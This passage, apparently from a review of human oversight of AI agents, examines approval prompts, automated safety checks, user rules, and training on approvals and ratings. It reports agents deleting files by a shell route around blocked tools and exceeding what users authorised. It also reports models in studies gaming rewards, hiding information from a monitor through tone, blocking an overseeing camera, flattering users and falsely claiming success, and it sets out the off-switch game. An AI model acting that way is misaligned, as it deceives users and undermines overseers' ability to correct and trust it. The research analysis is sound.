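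Others have had experiences like Yue's. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that models failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of them. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these 56 reports and lost it from its context in 28. Some reports involved both.

An agent can sometimes get around a gate even when the gate is outside the model. In 77 of the 290 reports, the software controlled its own file tools but not the shell. If it blocked the built-in delete tool, the agent could delete the same file with a shell command. Developers then try to block dangerous commands by their wording, but a file can be deleted in many ways, including by running a short program. A more reliable gate controls access to the file itself, whichever command the agent uses.

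### What the file reports reveal about prompts

Zhong and colleagues collected their reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. They classified 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Among the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

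They attribute causes to the model in 168 reports, to the software around it in 218 and to user review in 105. The categories overlap. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in setup.py to run.

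These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because the collection leaves out most of the successes. When a user reads a prompt and rejects a destructive command, there is usually nothing to report. The collection does show that some failures have little to do with attention, since a user who reads every word of "python3 setup.py" still doesn't know what it will do.

Zhong and colleagues propose staging an agent's changes for the user to review. YoloFS, their experimental file system, records what each command changed, lets the agent undo mistakes, and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the result. It prompts the user in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 stayed staged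 for the user. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system (99%) and needed fewer decisions from the user.

Those tests measured the agents and the file system, but a person would still have to spot the harmful change in a final list that might be long. Staging also can't help with an email or a payment, which takes effect outside the computer.

### Testing whether people stop a dangerous command

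For its August 2026 article, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an artificial coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

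The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, however long the session had run.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, a decline in attention when people must approve many requests in a row. Part of the drop may also reflect which testers were still answering after the 50th prompt, since those who worked quickly could have reached more prompts and read each one less carefully.

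With 1,053 testers, chance could move the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the rate applies to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. People responsible for a company's customer records might read more carefully. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

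Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low human score supports the decision it announced in the article to make the automated check the default for several groups of customers. The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their 13.6% doesn't show how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers caught 6 that the check had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A person who sees every prompt would therefore have added little here, partly because the commands that the check missed were also hard for people to catch.

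The automated check did less well on real cases. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what a user authorised. In most of the misses examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% missed in the August study, because the sample is small and Anthropic had strengthened the check before that study.

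The earlier test also found that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, it would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes matter little if the agent can do the task another way, but if the software referred every block to a person, each mistake would interrupt them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

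None of this shows that the check is better than a careful reviewer. The earlier article calls switching to it "arguably a regression" for people who already examine every action carefully, and the August article still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

### How the risk adds up over a session

If a session contains n dangerous commands and a reviewer catches each with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

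1 − dⁿ

With two commands and the testers' rate of 13.6%, this is 1 − 0.136², or 98%. With the automated check's rate of 89%, it is 21%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If instead 13.6% of reviewers caught every dangerous command and the rest caught none, the average detection rate would be the same. But the chance that at least one of two commands gets through would fall to 86.4%, because a reviewer who catches one also catches the other. Real reviewers probably fall between these two cases. Fatigue in a long session would raise the risk again, to 99.75% under the independence formula if reviewers caught only 5% of dangerous commands.

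By the same formula, reducing the number of dangerous proposals can matter more than improving review. If an agent proposes one dangerous command instead of two, the risk falls from 98% to 86%. To achieve the same reduction with two commands, the reviewer would have to raise the detection rate from 13.6% to 37%.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The company's earlier article gave 93%. But like the share of drafts sent unedited, this rate doesn't separate careful reviewers from careless ones. Three hypothetical reviewers, each with 1,000 prompts, have the same rate:

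| Reviewer | Bad requests received | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Objects to the wrong things | 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

A researcher can't tell them apart without knowing which requests were bad. The tester study is better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure because the researchers planted the dangerous command.

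Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear rarely and describe the agent's steps in plain language. But plans may also contain more that users want to change, and rejecting a plan may be the normal way to ask for a revision. Rejection is also less disruptive before the agent has started. Neither the 39% nor the 97% can be treated as a detection rate without a count of bad plans. If half of all plans were unsuitable, for example, reviewers who rejected 39% would still miss some of them.

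### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules could spare people most approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

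One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model ran some actions automatically and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | Automated check first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
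| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated check, but this difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

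Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, while "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" would have been the safest rule for private data, since no task required any, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants set the rules without knowing what would come up that day, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

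Personal preferences probably don't explain the differences in approval rates between the three groups, because preferences shouldn't vary so much with the permission system. Some participants may have approved a call to the airport to confirm their flight simply because they wanted the call, and nearly everyone in all three groups approved it. But excluding that action, people approved 61% of the remaining overreach prompts under their own rules, compared with 32% when they were asked to approve every action and 40% with the automated check.

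Yan can't identify why people with rules approved more. Perhaps the rules made the assistant seem safer, so approval prompts seemed like a formality. All three groups felt highly in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much they blocked.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Later recruits all joined the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar among the earlier participants alone. The conditions also differed in several ways at once. For example, the model in the second group passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so that group's 54% measures the participants' decisions, not the model's ability to block such actions.

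Rules in everyday language also depend on software that recognises which tools spend, send or delete. Yan set these categories by hand for the study and tested an automatic version separately. With simulated "never" rules, the automatic version failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### Showing what an action completes

Some harmful actions look acceptable on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user permits the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this action gives her no reason to refuse.

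The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half on harmful requests and half on legitimate ones, 960 in all. The simplest screen gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of all earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the log but connected them in a short statement above the buttons, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

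| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information. After adjustment, the combined statement did 7.9 points better than the plain log, but this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The combined statement also saved about five seconds per decision. When the harm depended on a chain through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen, so one summarising sentence may not be enough for such cases.

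Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a far higher share than most users see. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those shown the short description would stop 4 or 5 of the 10 and wrongly reject 83 harmless requests. Those shown the combined statement would stop 7 or 8 and wrongly reject 140, and they would spend about nine hours reading instead of four and a half.

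Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of harmful requests, Δd the rise in the detection rate, Δf the rise in the false-alarm rate and Δt the extra reading time. The better screen pays off when

p · Δd · H > (1 − p) · Δf · R + Δt

where H is the damage from one harmful action and R is the cost of one wrong rejection, both measured in time. Here Δd is 0.308, Δf is 0.058 and Δt is 16.9 seconds. If p is 0.01 and a wrong rejection costs a minute, H has to exceed about 6,600 seconds, or nearly two hours. Leaking a customer's invoices would probably cost more than that, whereas a badly named file would not. This favours a detailed screen for a few serious actions over the same screen for all of them.

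The combined statement also depends on the accuracy of the monitor that writes it. In a separate test without participants, the monitor recognised 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. When it could block actions itself, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A person who relies on the statement is likely to miss the harmful steps that the monitor misses.

### From approving to interrupting

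As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer steps individually. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code use, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

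Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. Default settings may explain part of this shift. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had.

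The rise in interruptions may have causes other than greater vigilance. Users who have switched off approval prompts can't reject a bad step at the prompt and have to interrupt instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to continue, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

Interrupting takes less attention than approving every step, but the user has to be watching and act faster than the agent. jc-aiwiki reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Yue noticed at once what her agent was doing, but it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails by the time she reached the computer.

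## What systems learn from approvals, edits and vetoes

A veto stops one email, but the software can also record it, and a developer can use the record to change what the system does next time. One click on "reject" then serves as both an intervention and training. The record also preserves the reviewer's mistakes. When a tired user approves a dangerous command, that approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

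### Vetoes that train a blocker

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person's vetoes to train software that then replaced the person. Their agents learned Atari games by trial and error, and the researchers defined certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded whether each proposed action was blocked or allowed, and the researchers used these records to train an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over for the rest of the agent's training.

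With oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner* the death rate was 1 in 10,000 frames, compared with 1 in 200 without oversight. Agents that received the penalty but no block kept causing occasional catastrophes. Even after the *Pong* agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3, so the penalty did not remove the need for a lasting block.

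An early version of the Blocker failed in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way to do this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited to die in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training images. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Errors in the human decisions had apparently caused some of the Blocker's weakness.

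Human time is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. The time needed is

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time per observation, ρ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N the number of attempts the Blocker needs to learn from. For *Pong* this was 0.8 seconds · 166 · 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rises to around 100,000, and the same training set would take 110 days to collect. The better a system behaves, the fewer vetoes it provides to learn from.

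Two of the researchers were the overseers, and they had chosen catastrophes that a person can recognise and avert at the last moment. The experiment shows how well software can copy good vetoes, but it did not test whether people's vetoes are usually that good.

Robotics researchers have since used human interventions in several other ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two earlier methods. RLIF treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, and HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective movements both as demonstrations and as part of the robot's own experience. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, while a human can still step in as a last resort.

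### Edits that become stored preferences

A system can also learn from edits without changing the model's weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for learning from edits, PRELUDE, and an algorithm, CIPHER. After a user edits a draft, CIPHER asks a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "informal, short, no closing", and stores the description with the context. For the next draft, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier contexts, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct these descriptions, which they couldn't do if the preference were stored in the weights.

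Gao and colleagues tested this with a simulated user, played by GPT-4, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. They measured the cost of editing as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

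CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Another method inferred one general preference from the first edits and applied it everywhere. Its edit distance on summaries was 65,218, which was worse than with no learning. One general preference can fail because preferences depend on the task, and a user who wants bullet points in her notes may not want them in a children's story.

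The checks with people were small. Three people edited a mix of outputs, changing 211 tokens in those from CIPHER and 98 in those written with the true preference. The researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the result does not show whether people's edits reveal their own preferences.

CIPHER also stores the preference behind a draft as confirmed if the user changes little or nothing, which is risky because the user may have missed errors. Most of the physicians in the simulated inbox study missed the planted errors, and a system like CIPHER would have treated many of their unedited replies as evidence that it had inferred their preferences correctly.

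### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses acceptances to change the model itself. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

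0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy is therefore to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions would have stayed almost the same if people worked as before (0.79 · 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

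Acceptance is a rough measure of quality, and what counts as acceptance depends on the software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. The system would therefore penalize the model for a suggestion that a programmer accepted after checking it for 15 seconds, and reward it for one that a programmer accepted without reading.

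Cursor extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor can release a version retrained on user responses as often as every five hours. In a comparison conducted among real users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's developers also describe two ways the training went wrong. At first, the software discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

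Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The claim about the reward is true by definition, but both failures occurred because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. The developers caught the second failure by monitoring how often the model edited, a separate measure from the reward.

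### Ratings that reward flattery

Training on users' approval can do more harm when the user can't see what went wrong or wants to hear something false. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in four situations:

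| Situation | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy-style chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
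| Asking political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In a further test of the therapy-style conversations, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from context and give them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

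The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much, since it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

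All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The study shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

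Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. That trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in it. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It then added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

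This is the company's own early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. Removing the ratings would probably not solve the problem, because the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested also often favoured agreement with a false belief. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. If training rewards telling people what they want to hear, more information about a user can help a model do that, as the simulated therapy conversations suggested.

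### When a system has reason to permit a veto

A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it couldn't then reach the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this reason disappears. Its imaginary robot is meant to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or veto it.

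Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 · 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

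If the person judges wrongly at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would wait only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

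They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, with an error rate of 1 / (1 + exp(|U|/β)), where U is the action's value and β measures how erratic the person is. With U at ±10 and β = 10, the person errs 27% of the time and waiting is worth 3.3. With β = 30, the error rate is 42%, waiting is worth 1.8, and the robot does better by acting.

People may miss bad actions more often than they reject good ones. If p is the probability that the action is bad, and d and f are the detection and false-alarm rates as before, the advantage of waiting over acting is

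10 · [p · d − (1 − p) · f]

The expression in brackets is the gain from stepping in, assuming every correction takes effect. Such a robot accepts a veto when it estimates that people's vetoes do more good than harm. If 1% of actions are bad and a reviewer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, f must be below about 0.14% for the robot to accept vetoes. If a bad action would cost 1,000 instead of 10, f could be as high as 14%. Accurate estimates of possible damage therefore matter as much as uncertainty about what people want.

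Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that giving the robot more doubt than the evidence justifies, so that it always waits, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. With another source of information, the robot might do better to disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself.

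Others have extended or recast the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as set by chance and seen by the person but not the robot. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps, and at each step an AI either acts or asks. The AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, without any built-in uncertainty about the person's wishes.

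The robot in the off-switch game values the result of an action, whereas training on approvals can reward approval itself. If a model gets 1 point for each approval and 0 for each veto, even one that prevents harm, it scores best by proposing whatever people are most likely to approve.

### Learning without resisting interruptions

A system may also learn to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards during training. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for each delivery through a supervised corridor and 8 for each delivery through an unsupervised one. If a supervisor stops it before it delivers on half of its trips through the supervised corridor, a robot that averages its results will value that route at 5 and switch to the other.

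Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise a solution from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, imposed from outside. Off-policy learning methods estimate how good the best available actions would be, even while the agent is doing something else. Such a method can learn the same policy as it would without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often they occur. The delivery robot would still value the supervised corridor at 10.

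This approach prevents the agent from learning from interruptions, whereas the Blocker's penalty and RLIF's negative reward deliberately train the agent on them. An agent that learns nothing from vetoes will propose the same bad action again, while one that learns from them may either stop proposing it or find a version that the reviewer doesn't recognise, as the *Road Runner* agent did in the corner of the screen.

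### Approval as the objective

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would rate most highly and are not trained on how the action turns out. The overseer's foresight limits what such an agent learns to plan.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for all the rewards that follow from it. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) uses only

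immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later. For example, suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.5 and 1.9 and favours trivial tests. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step, so it gives the model no reason to make the tests trivial.

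Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and high rewards, but the programs did badly on separate, better tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs, although both methods used the same reward at each step.

In a second experiment, the same kind of model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor almost never flagged. It wrote that a Welsh applicant with almost no money left after expenses had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but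 warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do it without blocking the camera.

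Approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

Programs and language models supplied all the approval in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works with human overseers. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. Sycophancy is usually single-step cheating, because one flattering reply earns approval at once. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, MONA could in principle remove the reward that advice earns through its effect on the user's later mood, but not the reward for immediate agreement.

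MONA also lowers performance somewhat. A model trained this way would be unlikely to discover a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts until it proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer judge by their results. Even then, each step has to be small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. For the systems of early 2025, they recommend closer monitoring instead.

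## Whether the power to intervene makes trust warranted

A veto gives the mailbox user good reason to trust her assistant only if she can use it to get better results. But people may trust a system more just because they can change what it does. Researchers have studied this mainly with forecasts, where a statistical model predicts a number and a person accepts, adjusts or ignores it.

### Forecasts that people can change

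Many people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a mathematics test and earned a larger bonus for more accurate forecasts. They knew nine facts about each student and learned that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

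Before they began, participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's. The groups below differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

| Permitted changes | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
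| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

The first study had 288 participants and the second 816. Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten, even though a two-percentile change makes little difference when the model is typically off by 17.5. The groups that could make changes also made more accurate forecasts, because more of their members used the model.

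In a third study, 818 people first made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged were the least satisfied, but they were significantly more accurate than those who could change them freely. The people who could make changes afterwards had a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to do so.

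Everyone had used the same model, so the difference in opinion can't reflect a difference in quality. Part of it may come from feedback, since the people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own and did not see how large their own errors would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that control raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so people seem to want some say over any imperfect adviser, human or not.

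### Greater use and better results

Later experiments have replicated the main finding. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also replicates the main finding, and reports that letting people influence an algorithm's input reduces aversion less than letting them change its output.

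Letting people adjust the model's predictions improved accuracy in the bicycle study, but only compared with a group in which many people had rejected the model. The average error was 128 bicycles when people could change nothing, 110 when they could make limited changes and 100 when they could use the predictions freely. The model's average error was about 80. Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

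A simple formula separates the two effects. Let u be the share of people who use the model, m its average error, k the error that their changes add, and o the average error of people who forecast on their own. The overall error is

u · (m + k) + (1 − u) · o

Suppose that the model's average error is 17.5 percentiles and that people working without it have an average error of 25. If 47% of people use the model and can't change its output, the overall error is 21.5. If letting people change the output raises use to 71% but their changes add one percentile of error, the overall error falls to 20.4. If everyone used the model unchanged, the overall error would be 17.5. Control therefore helps when people would otherwise reject a good system.

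If an assistant already handles every task, however, u is 1 whether or not the user can intervene, so an approval gate can't improve results by increasing use. It improves them only if k is negative, meaning that the user's changes remove more error than they add.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured this more directly, using the same student-forecasting task with 292 people. Participants chose whether to receive forecasts from an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to use the forecast unchanged, while the other could change it. Being able to change the forecast raised the share of choices for the algorithm by 7 percentage points from 66%, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

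The participants were no better at catching the worst forecasts. They adjusted 60% of those with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. But they had the same facts as the algorithm, so they could not have seen from the screen that a student had done far better than her profile suggested. A doctor who can examine the patient may do better, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can help when people know something the algorithm does not.

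Algorithm aversion is also not universal. The 66% in this experiment preferred the algorithm even without control, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Control does not always raise trust either, since it made no significant difference to overall trust in Bogani and colleagues' study of editable concepts.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

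People using an AI can do better than they would alone but still worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results are closely relevant to approval and override.

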